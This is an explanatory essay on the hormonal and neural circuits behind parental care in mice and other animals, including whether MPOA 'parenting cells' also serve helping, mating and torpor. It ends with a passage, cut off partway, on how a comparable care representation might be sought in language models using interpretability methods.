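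Brown's laboratory has since studied one pathway through which prolactin acts, the MPOA cells that have prolactin receptors and project to the VTA (Clarkson, Perkinson and colleagues, 2026, *A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice*). The projection was active when mice interacted with pups. Stimulating it released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and made virgin females interact with pups more, while inhibiting it blocked the dopamine release that pups normally cause. When the researchers removed prolactin's action on this projection, mothers did not show the usual rise in interaction with pups after birth.

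The paper's abstract reports that the stimulated virgins interacted more with pups. The University of Otago, where the team works, goes further and says they "suddenly acted like devoted new mothers". In earlier work, stimulating the galanin fibres to the VTA made mice work harder to reach pups, but the cells those fibres come from showed little activity during care. The cells with prolactin receptors are active during care, which makes them a better candidate for raising a mother's motivation.

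Prolactin also changes how some cells respond to oxytocin. In *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, Logeman, Horvath and colleagues (2025) recorded from a small group of excitatory cells near the MPOA, in a strip of tissue beside a fluid-filled cavity. The cells became active when a mother met pups, mostly within the first minute. They did not respond in fathers or in virgins of either sex.

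The team worked out a probable sequence of events:

1. A nursing mother's high prolactin activates the prolactin receptors on these cells.
2. The receptors activate Stat5b, a protein that switches genes on.
3. One of those genes is the gene for the oxytocin receptor, which the cells produce in mothers but hardly at all in virgins.
4. When a mother meets her pups, oxytocin can now excite the cells.
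5. The cells in turn excite the MPOA neurons that have both galanin and the calcitonin receptor.

Some of these steps have firmer support than others. The evidence for Stat5b's role is indirect, since it comes from which stretches of DNA are open in mothers' cells. For the fourth step, the team applied a drug that mimics oxytocin to slices of brain. Cells from mothers became much more active, but cells from virgin females did not. For the last step, they stimulated the cells while no pups were present. The share of galanin neurons with Fos rose from 8% to 48% in mothers and from 13% to 46% in virgin females, so the connection already exists before pregnancy.

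Stimulating the cells in virgin females made them retrieve pups sooner and crouch over them for longer. Silencing the cells in mothers had no clear effect. The cells can therefore promote care, but mothers evidently can manage without them. Deleting the oxytocin or prolactin receptor from excitatory cells in the same strip slowed mothers' retrieval but did not affect grooming, crouching or nest building. It is puzzling that removing a receptor had more effect than silencing the whole group of cells. Logeman and colleagues suggest that losing the receptor may lead to further changes in the circuit. The deletions could also have affected neighbouring excitatory cells.

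### Oxytocin matters most at the start

The hormone oxytocin seems to do more to start parental care than to sustain it. Delivering it to the brains of rats and sheep helps maternal behaviour begin, and blocking it delays the onset. Mice that lack oxytocin or its receptor are slower to begin caring for pups, but once they have begun, they show deficits that Jamieson and Kohl describe as "surprisingly subtle".

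Studies of Caesarean births support the same conclusion. Early studies found that rats still showed plenty of maternal behaviour after a Caesarean, so pregnancy alone must do much to prepare the mother. More recent work found that mothers retrieved pups later and groomed them less after a Caesarean, and that extra oxytocin partly corrected this.

Deleting the oxytocin receptor only from the MPOA did not affect how mothers retrieved pups or how long they crouched, although they produced less milk. Feller, McGinity and Cafferty (2025), in *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain*, accept the result but point out that the study measured few kinds of behaviour. The pups were underweight, and the mothers may have been less attentive in ways the study did not record. Feller and colleagues also describe virgin females without the receptor that retrieved fewer pups under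 stress, a deficit that tests in a calm home cage could miss.

### Learning to care without pregnancy

Virgin rats that at first avoid pups often start caring for them after living with them for several days, a change researchers call sensitisation. It happens even in females without ovaries, and in females without a pituitary gland, which releases prolactin and many other hormones into the blood. So although pregnancy is a powerful way to switch care on, living with pups can do it too.

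Experience with pups seems to act on much the same circuit. Jamieson and Kohl report that in female mice, repeated exposure to pups increases activity in the MPOA, engages dopamine cells, and weakens pathways that make pups unpleasant, including the route from the BNST to the lateral habenula that responds to distress calls. Males can become sensitised too.

Sensitisation involves oxytocin, so calling it "hormone-free" would be slightly misleading. The neurons that make oxytocin become more active as female mice get used to pups, and artificially activating one group of them is enough to make virgin females retrieve pups. Sensitisation can happen without the ovaries and the pituitary, but it probably needs at least one of the chemical signals that pregnancy uses.

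Virgin female mice also learn to care for pups faster when they live with a mother and her litter. They learn partly by watching the mother and partly because she steers them towards the pups or the nest. A visual pathway to the oxytocin neurons and those neurons' connection to the auditory cortex contribute.

Virgin mice can become more parental without copying a mother. Jamieson and Kohl cite an experiment in which virgins did so after seeing videos of adult mice that weren't looking after pups. The sight of other mice may have aroused the virgins socially and excited their oxytocin neurons, making an existing tendency to care easier to bring out.

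Laboratory mice are awkward for studying what switches care on, because many virgin females care for pups at their first meeting, whereas most wild virgin females kill them. Feller and colleagues note that the delay before care begins ranges from seconds in inbred mice to several days in rats, so an experiment on laboratory mice may start with animals that are already close to caring for pups.

### How males stop attacking pups

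Androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone, make virgin males more likely to attack pups. When Logeman and colleagues deleted the androgen receptor from MPOA galanin neurons in adult virgin males, the males stopped attacking pups and groomed them more, although they did not build nests faster or crouch for longer. In virgin females, the team added an always-active androgen receptor to neurons with both galanin and the calcitonin receptor, and fewer of these females retrieved pups.

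Logeman and colleagues compared which genes these neurons used and found that fathers barely differed from virgin males, which suggests that fatherhood does not undo what androgens do to the neurons. The sexes differed greatly, and mothers differed from every other group. The change in fathers may instead lie in the signals that reach the neurons. Earlier recordings found more excitable MPOA cells in fathers than in hostile virgins, but those cells had a different marker, Trpc5, so both findings could be right.

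In *Synaptic plasticity in the medial preoptic area of male mice*, Ito, Sato and colleagues (2025) found a change of this kind in the input from the medial amygdala. They activated the incoming fibres with light and recorded how MPOA neurons responded in brain slices. Inhibition outweighed excitation in 10 of 12 neurons from virgin males, but in only 3 of 14 from males that had mated and then lived with their pregnant partner but had not yet met a pup. Of the recorded neurons whose type the team checked, 85% had galanin.

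Neither mating nor living with a pregnant female reduced the inhibition on its own. Males that had only lived with a pregnant female kept attacking pups throughout four days of testing. Some that had only mated became parental over the four days, even though their inhibition had not fallen beforehand, so there must be other ways for a male to become parental. Weakening the connection with light reduced the proportion of males that attacked, which shows that the connection's strength has some influence on behaviour and isn't merely a by-product of mating.

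Blocking a signalling process inside the MPOA neurons restored the inhibition, so something in these cells had been suppressing it. Living with pups brought a second change, stronger inhibition in the part of the BNST whose destruction stops virgin males from killing pups. A male mouse apparently becomes less hostile in stages, some of them before his pups are born.

Oxytocin takes part in this change too. Bales, Finnerty-Haggerty and colleagues (2026), in *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals*, describe experiments in which stimulating oxytocin neurons made virgin males parental. They attribute this partly to oxytocin suppressing MPOA cells with the calcitonin receptor, and say that silencing those cells reduces infanticide. I find this hard to reconcile with Logeman and colleagues' results. When they silenced the cells with both galanin and the calcitonin receptor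 in virgin females, most of the females attacked pups. Either the broader group of cells with the calcitonin receptor includes cells with opposite effects, or one of the accounts is mistaken.

Male African striped mice vary far more than laboratory mice in how they treat pups. Some groom and huddle over any pup they meet, while others ignore or kill them. In 2026 Forrest Rogers, Ricardo Mallarino, Catherine Peña and colleagues traced much of the difference to agouti, a gene better known for its effect on coat colour. According to The Transmitter's *Single gene sways caregiving circuits, behavior in male mice*, males that lived alone for about two months after weaning tended to become caring adults, while males kept in groups tended to be indifferent or hostile. The caring males had more activity and less agouti expression in the MPOA.

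When the researchers then used a virus to raise agouti levels in the brain, males became less interested in pups, and some became aggressive. Moving hostile males out of their group to live alone for 16 days lowered their agouti levels and made them more tolerant. The team found similar types of cell in the MPOA of males that cared for pups and males that didn't, so caring doesn't seem to require an extra circuit.

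How agouti does this is less clear. The Transmitter describes its protein as activating melanocortin receptors, but *Modulation of social behavior by the agouti pigmentation gene* describes it as blocking them, which is how it affects fur. Blocking is the more likely mechanism here too. It is also unclear how the laboratory housing relates to life in the wild, where group-living striped mice share the care of their young. Crowding, rather than company itself, might raise agouti in captivity, but nobody has yet identified the cue.

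### What hunger and stress do to care

A few hours without food can make a virgin female mouse attack pups. In *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025) found that about 60% of virgin females attacked pups after food deprivation, including some that had cared for pups earlier the same day. The effect levelled off after about three hours, and feeding the mice reduced it. Hungry females were no more likely than before to attack adult mice.

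Hunger can make female mice attack pups, and this effect depends on AgRP neurons, the cells that drive hunger. Activating these neurons made well-fed females attack, and inhibiting them in hungry females largely prevented attacks. Stimulating only the fibres that run from these neurons to the medial preoptic area (MPOA) had no effect when done during the encounter with pups or for 15 minutes beforehand. When the stimulation beforehand lasted 30 minutes, all five mice attacked.

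The delay suggests a slow chemical messenger. AgRP neurons release several, and the one responsible appears to be neuropeptide Y (NPY). Reducing NPY in the fibres to the MPOA delayed the attacks without making the mice eat less, while reducing the AgRP peptide itself made no difference.

The hungry mice probably did not mistake pups for food. AgRP neurons normally quieten when a hungry mouse comes across food, but they became more active when these mice investigated pups.

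Hunger had this effect on some females and not others, partly because they were at different stages of their reproductive cycle. After losing access to food, 32% attacked in oestrus, when females are fertile, and 70% attacked in metestrus, the stage that follows. The attack rate tracked the ratio of progesterone to oestradiol better than it tracked either hormone alone. Pregnant females have much more of both hormones but a similar ratio, and they attacked at about the rate the ratio predicted. However, the ratio is poor at predicting what any one mouse will do. A model fitted to individual females had an R² of only 0.07.

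Both influences act on HCN channels, pores in the membrane that help keep MPOA neurons active and excitable. The ratio of the hormones affects how many of these channels a neuron has, and NPY inhibits them. To use invented numbers, if a neuron needs at least 3 working channels to stay excitable and hunger blocks 4, it needs at least 7 in total to stay excitable during hunger.

| Stage of cycle (invented data) | Working channels when fed | Working channels when hungry | Still excitable when hungry? |
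|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrus | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Metestrus | 5 | 1 | No |

A fed mouse in metestrus and a hungry mouse in oestrus both keep enough HCN channels for the neuron to stay active. Only hunger and metestrus together silence it. Cao and colleagues tested this by blocking HCN channels in the MPOA of well-fed females, which made them attack pups without changing how much they ate. Deleting the oestrogen receptor from the MPOA had no effect on fed females, but when hungry, all the females without the receptor attacked. The team had expected about 40% to attack, based on their stages of the cycle.

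Stress can also make rats and mice retrieve, groom and nurse pups less, and in extreme cases attack them. One signal involved is corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH), which the brain releases under stress. Jamieson and Kohl describe experiments in which CRH delivered to the brains of virgin rats suppressed retrieval and grooming, and at higher doses led them to kill pups. CRH mainly impairs nursing and retrieval when it acts in the MPOA, and causes neglect when it acts in part of the BNST.

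Experience with pups makes caring behaviour more resistant to hunger and stress. Virgin females that are used to pups don't attack them when hungry, and rats with previous experience of pups don't become infanticidal after CRH. Mothers are even more resistant. When a threat appears, a mother mouse tends to run towards an exposed pup and carry it to safety, whereas another mouse would flee.

### Slow changes and fast ones

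Some of these influences change the circuit over days or weeks, while others affect what it does in the next few minutes or hours. Researchers can tell them apart by varying when they intervene. If a hormone only prepares the circuit, removing it after that should have little effect on parental care.

Feller and colleagues describe experiments in which mother rats licked and groomed their pups less if researchers removed their ovaries within 24 hours of the birth. Surgery two or three days after the birth did not abolish their care. Progesterone shows a similar pattern. Extra progesterone in late pregnancy prevents rats from becoming maternal on time, but their own progesterone rises again while they are nursing and they don't abandon their young. In male mice, progesterone implants made non-fathers more likely to attack pups but did not disturb the care that fathers already gave.

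Fathers seem to need prolactin at the time they are caring for pups. Blocking its release in male mice when they mated did not affect their later care, but blocking it while they were with pups stopped them retrieving, and replacing the hormone restored the behaviour. In mothers, however, prolactin probably acts both immediately and over a longer period, since it can quickly alter a cell's membrane and also switch on the gene for the oxytocin receptor.

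The changes that Ammari and colleagues found in pregnancy also wear off at different rates. Those that outlast the hormones are the best candidates to explain why a mother's behaviour stays changed.

| Influence | How quickly it acts | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs to galanin neurons (progesterone) | Within 10 days of pregnancy | At least a month after birth |
| Quieter galanin neurons (oestradiol) | Within 10 days of pregnancy | Past the birth, but gone a month later |
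| More excitable galanin neurons (oestradiol) | Within 10 days of pregnancy | Until about the birth |
| Repeated contact with pups | Days in rats, often less in mice | Weeks to months |
| Hunger | About 2 to 3 hours | Falls within an hour or two of feeding |
| Stimulating AgRP fibres in the MPOA | Between 15 and 30 minutes | Not established |

These all act more slowly than the BNST attack cells, which act within a second. Slow changes set how easily a pup's smell or call activates the care cells, and competition between care and attack cells can then determine almost immediately whether the animal cares for the pup or attacks it.

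The slow changes may also explain why stimulating galanin neurons with light triggers grooming and little else. Ammari and colleagues suspect that the light activates different neurons from the small set that drives care in late pregnancy. Pregnancy also adds inputs to the neurons and reduces their background firing, and experimenters can't yet reproduce those changes with light.

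## Do the parenting cells serve only parenting?

Mice that lose most of the galanin cells in their MPOA become poor parents, but the same cells might also contribute to mating, sleep or helping another adult. Researchers differ on how specialised the cells are. In the introduction to their review, Jamieson and Kohl attribute parental behaviour to "dedicated neural circuits", but in the conclusion they ask whether it comes instead from general social circuits that also serve mating, aggression and helping.

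### The case for specialised cells

Kohl and colleagues expect natural selection to have produced hard-wired circuits for looking after young, because this care demands sacrifices and brings the carer no immediate benefit. That is a good reason to look for such circuits, but selection could also have given a role in parenting to cells that already did something else.

The cells themselves provide better evidence. Killing the galanin cells severely impairs care in both sexes, as Miyamichi points out. In Kohl and colleagues' recordings, the cells showed much the same activity pattern in mothers, fathers and virgin females, and they barely responded when the mice met other adults. Mouth and face movements like those a mouse makes with a pup did not activate them, so the signal was not just a by-product of movement. In mothers, their activity fell during eating, self-grooming and sniffing food.

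Stimulating the galanin fibres to the PAG or the VTA had similarly narrow effects. It changed how mice groomed or approached pups, but not how they behaved towards adult intruders.

Wu and colleagues also found that mating and parenting activate different subsets of galanin cells. Someone who believes in a dedicated circuit can therefore still argue that particular subsets of these cells are for parenting, even if not every galanin cell is, let alone the whole MPOA.

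The narrower claim fits these results well. Its weak point is that the adults in the stimulation tests were intruders, which a resident mouse has reasons to investigate or fight but hardly any reason to help. If pups were the only animals in need, a cell that responds to any animal in need would seem to respond only to pups.

### Grooming a stressed adult

Mice groom companions that have been stressed. Sun, Hong and Wu (2026), in *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice*, describe this grooming as relieving the recipient's stress, which makes it prosocial. They also found that mice that had received more grooming after their own stress later groomed others more.

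Fangmiao Sun, a colleague of Hong and Wu, led a study of whether this grooming relies on the parenting cells. The study appeared in Nature in March 2026, and Neuroscience News reprints the abstract in *Brain’s Parenting Hub Redirects Care Toward Peers*. The mice that cared for pups most also groomed stressed adults most. General sociability did not account for the link, according to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*.

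This correlation could arise without shared cells if, for example, some mice received more grooming earlier in life and became more inclined to groom anyone. The team therefore manipulated the MPOA and was able to both raise and lower the amount of grooming that stressed adults received. Caring for pups and grooming adults also activated partly overlapping groups of MPOA cells.

The most informative experiments used activity-dependent labelling, a genetic method that puts a lasting tag on cells that are active during a chosen period. Researchers can later silence the tagged cells while the animal is doing something else. Silencing cells that had been active with pups made mice groom stressed adults less. MPOA cells active during the grooming of adults were also necessary for normal pup grooming.

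The abstract calls the overlap partial and gives no figure. To interpret the overlap, we would need to know its size and how much overlap to expect by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the MPOA had 1,000 cells and each of the two behaviours activated 100 of them. If the two sets were unrelated, about 10 cells would belong to both. An overlap of 40 would be four times the number expected by chance, but 60 cells in each set would still be active in only one of the behaviours.

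In that example, silencing the pup set would remove 40 of the 100 cells used for grooming adults. Losing those 40 might explain the reduced grooming. But the other 60 pup cells might also matter, if they normally help to excite the cells for adults. In an abstract for a talk, Sun calls the two groups "functionally interdependent", which fits either explanation.

Another possibility is that the cells promote gentle touch in general rather than care. This could explain both results, because the reverse experiment, as the abstract describes it, affected pup grooming, and the adults were groomed too. Pup retrieval would be a better test, because mice do not normally carry other adults to the nest. If silencing the cells tagged during adult grooming also impaired retrieval, gentle touch would be a much weaker explanation.

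Both behaviours also depend on a path from the MPOA to the VTA, and dopamine rises in the nucleus accumbens during both. The published abstract describes dopamine release only as associated with the behaviours, whereas Sun's talk abstract describes it as required for them. Dopamine release could accompany grooming without causing it, so UCLA Health's suggestion that helping is "intrinsically rewarding" goes slightly beyond the published abstract.

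Kohl and colleagues had found that stimulating galanin fibres to the VTA did not change behaviour towards adults. Both results can be right, because the adults in that experiment were intruders and other kinds of MPOA cell also project to the VTA. The projection may even contain separate pathways, one of them formed by the cells with prolactin receptors. Recording from those cells while a mother grooms a stressed adult would show whether their pathway is only for pups.

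UCLA Health presents the study as the first direct neural evidence that helping evolved from parental care. That hypothesis predicts shared cells, and Jamieson and Kohl also count them in its favour. Experiments on one living species can't show which behaviour came first. But silencing worked in both directions, which is the best evidence so far against a circuit that serves only pups.

### Mating, sleep and torpor

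Jamieson and Kohl report that the MPOA's Esr1 cells, which help mice approach and retrieve pups, also contribute to mating and torpor. Torpor is a state in which a hungry animal saves energy by letting its body temperature and metabolism fall.

In *Estrogen-sensitive medial preoptic area neurons coordinate torpor in mice*, Zhang, Reis and colleagues (2020) activated the Esr1 cells with a drug. Within an hour the mice's core temperature fell below 30 °C. Their metabolic rate dropped by more than half, and four hours after the injection their heart rate had fallen from nearly 780 beats a minute to about 400. Twelve of 42 females stayed below 31 °C for more than 20 hours.

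The team also tested whether the cells are recruited for torpor and needed for it. By these tests, which researchers also apply to care, they are torpor cells. During a long fast, the cells showed larger bursts of activity when the mice were cold than when they were warm. Killing many of the cells made bouts of torpor shorter and shallower, but did not clearly reduce how many bouts the mice began.

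The most likely explanation is that the label "Esr1 cells" covers several groups of cells. In brain slices, just over half of 108 such cells fired markedly faster when warmed. Some Esr1 cells excite their targets and others inhibit them. The connections differ too. Delivering the drug only to the arcuate nucleus, another part of the hypothalamus, produced the full drop in temperature, whereas the fibres that change care in the galanin experiments run to the PAG and the VTA.

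A coarse label can therefore make two separate groups of cells look like one group with two functions. Suppose a label covers 100 cells, of which 20 promote retrieval, 30 promote torpor and 50 do neither. One laboratory activates all 100 briefly with light and sees more retrieval. Another activates them for hours with a drug and sees torpor. Both results would be correct for the labelled cells as a group, although no single cell promotes both retrieval and torpor.

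As a label, galanin has the same problem. Tsuneoka and Funato note that galanin cells in the preoptic area, the larger region that includes the MPOA, are involved in sleep as well as parenting. This doesn't show that the same individual cells do both.

Overlap with mating is harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues' two subsets of galanin cells suggest that parenting and mating use separate cells, but in marmosets the MPOA cells for the two behaviours partly overlap. A close link between them would be useful in any case, because many female rodents become fertile again soon after giving birth, when they may be motivated both to mate and to look after a litter. Jamieson and Kohl suggest that connections within the MPOA could help the animal switch between mating and parenting, although researchers know little about those connections.

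Coarse labels explain Fangmiao Sun's results less easily, because her team tagged cells by their activity rather than by a gene. But activity tags are also coarse, because they mark every cell that was active during the chosen period, including cells that responded to the smell of another mouse or to the excitement of meeting one.

How strongly researchers stimulate a group of cells can matter as much as which group they choose. Jamieson and Kohl describe inhibitory cells in the medial amygdala that make male mice groom pups when stimulated weakly with light, but can make them kill pups when stimulated more strongly. Stronger light may reach additional cells, so this could be another case of mixed subgroups. Or the same cells could contribute to opposite behaviours at different levels of activity, in which case even a perfect label would not pick out cells with a single function.

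### Routes to helping outside the MPOA

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, found a route for helping that starts outside the MPOA, which is evidence against the MPOA being the brain's general circuit for care. They injected melittin, the main pain-causing substance in bee venom, into the back of a mouse's neck, where it could not easily groom itself. Its cagemate soon began to groom it and lick the injury. A local anaesthetic given with the melittin reduced this response, so the cagemate was reacting to the pain and not just to the injection.

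The route starts with cells in the paraventricular nucleus (PVN), a part of the hypothalamus that helps control stress. These cells release the hormone vasopressin, which excites cells in the medial part of the central amygdala, a different structure from the medial amygdala. The central amygdala cells then send signals to the VTA.

When the team killed the amygdala cells that respond to vasopressin, mice took longer to start grooming an injured cagemate and groomed it less. Killing the cells also reduced grooming of cagemates that had received electric shocks. The mice's anxiety, sociability, interest in unfamiliar mice and grooming of themselves did not change. When the team activated the cells with light, mice approached and groomed even healthy cagemates, but they showed wound-licking behaviour only when the cagemate was injured.

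Geng and colleagues call this circuit dedicated, and it passes more tests of selectivity than most circuits do. But stimulating the amygdala cells with no other mouse in the box produced rhythmic licking movements directed at nothing, so the cells evidently drive part of the licking action as well as any wish to help. Fadok (2026), in *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, also questions the word "dedicated", because the circuit might instead turn any social arousal into friendly contact. Fadok recommends testing unfamiliar animals, other relationships and other kinds of stress. He also recommends testing more females, since most experiments on mechanism used males.

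Fadok points out that the recordings measured the combined activity of many cells. They therefore cannot show whether the same cells respond first to a companion's distress and then during grooming, or whether two intermixed groups respond, one to distress and the other during grooming. The same limitation applies to much of the work on parenting.

Geng and colleagues did not test how the mice treated pups, so it is unclear whether this route contributes to parenting. It may not be independent of the MPOA, because Kohl and colleagues found that galanin cells receive direct input from the PVN's vasopressin cells and send signals back to them. Nobody has shown that these are the same vasopressin cells that excite the amygdala, but the two systems can clearly influence each other, and both reach the VTA.

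Responses to other kinds of distress may involve other circuits. The preprint *An oxytocin-gated circuit from the hypothalamus silences olfactory tubercle neurons* reports that mice need an oxytocin pathway from the PVN to the olfactory tubercle, an area involved in smell and reward, to groom anaesthetised companions. By contrast, Geng and colleagues' mice groomed companions in pain normally even if they could not make oxytocin. Sun's talk abstract reports that the medial amygdala regulates attempts to revive unresponsive mice. Helping another adult seems to include several behaviours that start in different brain areas, and the MPOA is only one of those areas.

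Looking after pups can also depend on more than the MPOA, especially when it involves something unpleasant. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, placed pups on the far side of a shallow pool, which mice dislike crossing. When the water was deepest, virgin females that had lived with a mother and her litter rescued pups more successfully than mothers did. The mothers were more skilled at carrying pups, but seemed to dislike the water more.

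The team then compared Fos in virgins that freed pups trapped in tubes across the water and virgins that did not. *Illuminating the neural correlates of infant care under adversity*, an account by one of the researchers, reports more activity in the rescuers in part of the preoptic area and in the anterior cingulate cortex, lateral septum, basolateral amygdala and brainstem. The comparison covered many brain areas in only four rescuers and three non-rescuers, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The comparison also cannot separate caring for the pups from coping with the water.

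When a virgin animal rescues an unrelated pup, the rescue counts as both parental care and prosocial behaviour. Some of the overlap between parenting and helping therefore comes from how people classify behaviours, and would exist whatever the cells were doing.

### What scans of parents can show

Human studies have mostly measured brain activity while parents look at babies. PsyPost's *First time fathers show distinct brain responses to their own babies* describes one study in which researchers scanned 32 first-time fathers about eight months after the birth. During the scan, the fathers watched silent clips of their own baby, an unfamiliar baby, their pregnant partner and an unfamiliar pregnant woman. They had also answered questionnaires about bonding and parenting stress.

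A brain area may respond more to a father's own baby than to a stranger's simply because he knows his baby. Including his partner helps to separate familiarity from something particular to the baby, because the difference in response between the two babies can be compared with the difference between his partner and an unfamiliar woman. Other explanations, such as greater attention or pride, remain possible.

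Even a perfectly controlled scan would test only whether the area becomes active. A link between that activity and answers about bonding would not show that the area contributes to care, because spending time with a baby could strengthen both. Evidence that the area is necessary for care would have to come from people in whom it is damaged or its activity changes.

Scans are also poorly suited to settling the dispute over shared cells. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, averaged over many neurons. If separate groups of cells for parenting and for helping adults lay side by side in the human MPOA, they would look like one active area. Jamieson and Kohl describe responses to infants in reward areas and parts of the frontal cortex, which are also active in many other situations. The human evidence is therefore compatible with either a dedicated circuit or a shared one.

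### One circuit for one behaviour?

Jamieson and Kohl conclude that the overlaps count against "a simple one-circuit-one-behaviour view". They suggest that shared cells may produce a specific behaviour depending on how the animal's state and surroundings recruit them. Earlier findings on hunger, hormones and experience support this, since all three change what an existing circuit does. Their conclusion seems right for the MPOA as a whole, but the evidence does not yet rule out small groups of cells that serve only parenting.

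The MPOA clearly serves more than parenting, and so do the Esr1 cells taken as one group. The galanin cells are more selective, as they respond little to ordinary adults and a separate subset serves mating. Researchers have yet to report the most important test, which is whether the galanin subsets that respond to pups also respond to an adult in distress. The cells that Sun's team tagged during pup care don't serve only parenting, because animals also need them to groom stressed adults.

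The evidence that the circuit is general seems stronger for the animals giving care than for those receiving it. Much the same circuit supports care in mothers, fathers, virgins and juveniles. Shinozuka, Yano-Nashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *A calcitonin receptor-expressing subregion of the medial preoptic area*, extend the finding to marmosets, where part of the MPOA is involved in how animals other than the parents tolerate infants. Besides infants, the recipients include stressed adult mice, but it isn't known whether helping a companion in pain needs the MPOA at all.

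The circuit's role in grooming stressed adults is a failure of selectivity if its function is parenting, but a success for generality if its function is looking after others in need. The same problem of definition arose with hunger. A broad definition of care can include grooming adults, but not mating or torpor, which count against the MPOA and the Esr1 cells on either definition.

Better labels would help, but the deciding experiment is to follow the same individual cells while one mouse mates, fights, looks after pups and grooms a stressed companion. Jamieson and Kohl call for recordings of this kind. If some cells are active only with pups, and silencing just those cells leaves other behaviours unaffected, there is a dedicated parenting circuit inside a shared region. If nearly every cell that responds to pups also takes part in other behaviours, the phrase "parenting cells" describes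 only one of their functions.

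## What would a care circuit look like in a language model, and how would one test for it?

Neuroscientists still need to follow individual MPOA cells across different behaviours, but the equivalent recording is routine in a language model. Researchers can read every activation on every task, remove a component, restore it and rerun the same prompt. Knowing what to look for is harder, because a model has no MPOA and its parts match those of a brain only roughly.

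### Matching a brain's parts to a model's

A direction or an SAE feature is the closest thing a model has to a cell type. Like the galanin label, it lets researchers measure, remove or activate one small part of a large system. But galanin is a physical marker that exists independently of theories about parenting, and two laboratories can use it to target the same kind of cell in different mice. Researchers derive a direction from examples of the behaviour they want to explain, so badly chosen examples give them a misleading direction. They also can't simply reuse it in another model, because each training run arranges the activations differently.

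Single neurons make even worse labels, because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Suppose a model has only two neurons, with care along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and politeness along (0.71, −0.71). Silencing the first neuron would damage both concepts, but removing the care direction would leave politeness intact because the two directions are at right angles.

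Now suppose the same two neurons also represent sadness, along (1, 0). Two neurons can't represent a third direction at right angles to the other two, so sadness overlaps with both. Removing care turns sadness into (0.5, −0.5), which is weaker than before and points along politeness. The model would then write worse sad stories, and a researcher might conclude that care and sadness share a mechanism when only their directions overlap. Real models have thousands of neurons per layer, so most overlaps are much smaller, but they also have far more concepts to represent.

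A hormonal state changes how a mouse responds to the same pup, and a prompt, an assigned character or fine-tuning can change a model's responses in a similar way. The effect of a prompt ends with the conversation, much as the effect of hunger ends soon after a meal. An assigned character, such as a gruff mechanic, usually comes from an instruction at the start and lasts as long as that instruction remains in the model's input. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Its effect is closer to that of pregnancy, which adds lasting inputs to the galanin neurons.

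A character instruction differs from a hormone in a way that complicates experiments. Progesterone and a pup's cry reach the brain by different routes, so a researcher can change one and keep the other constant. A model receives the instruction and the user's message as one stretch of text, so if the instruction contains the word "compassionate", the activations will reflect that word as well as any change in how the model treats the user.

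Evolution loosely resembles gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, because both improve a system through many small changes. But evolution shapes a genome, which builds a brain that then learns, whereas gradient descent sets the weights directly. Evolution also favours parents whose young survive, while training to predict the next word gives a network no comparable advantage for looking after others.

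### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has a theory of the brain that makes this last difference more precise. As the magazine Asterisk describes the theory, the brain has a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, produces little of use at birth and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has mostly innate rules and supplies the rewards and other signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns to pursue.

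The MPOA is part of the hypothalamus, so on this theory parental care starts in the steering subsystem. That subsystem's circuits are innate, so they can't contain a concept such as "my daughter's teacher", yet a parent can react strongly to a call from that teacher. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that the brain has circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to use a person's current thoughts to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do.

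Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. Innate circuits make a baby laugh at mild danger in a safe setting, such as tickling. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of thought come before laughter, and eventually a joke can trigger the laughter. By the same reasoning, a parent who once responded only to crying could come to respond to a worrying text message.

The theory has some support from a 2023 study, cited in Asterisk, by Fei Chen and colleagues. They found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Many specialised cells would be needed there if those regions hold the specific instructions that evolved. But a variety of cells is not evidence of Thought Assessors, and Asterisk describes the theory as "far from validated in its details". The mouse experiments also suggest that the steering subsystem is less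 fixed than the outline implies, since hormones and experience with pups both alter the MPOA.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes points out that training a language model on human text turns observations directly into behaviour. If people tend to write a certain word in a certain context, the model becomes more likely to do the same. By contrast, a person who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but joins it only if they want some. A model can therefore produce kind text because people wrote kind text, without having any drive to be kind.

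Byrnes attributes about 99% of current models' skilled behaviour to this kind of imitation. In his partly made-up example, the chance of a model producing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training and 0.1% after training on text. Training on people's or other models' judgements raises it to 1%, and practice on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Training on text therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance increases, which is about 95% rather than 99%, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

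If Byrnes is right, a language model has something like a learning subsystem but nothing like a hypothalamus. Assistant training uses rewards, but they come from outside the model and stop when training ends. Researchers looking for care in a model should therefore expect a learned representation, closer to a person's knowledge of what kindness involves than to the circuit that makes a mouse fetch a pup.

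Such a representation could still matter a great deal. Byrnes thinks assistant training favours some of the patterns a model has already learned over others. A component that made the model favour considerate patterns could pass all five tests without being a drive. He also expects imitation to matter less as models are trained more on checkable tasks, so a result from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

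### Is there any reason to expect a separate component?

To predict stories, letters and advice columns well, a language model needs some representation of who cares for whom. When a child in a novel coughs at night, for example, the next sentence depends on whether the adult in the room is her mother or a burglar. Assistant training then rewards considerate replies to many kinds of request. Strengthening one component that affects all these replies may be easier than changing the model's response to each kind of request separately.

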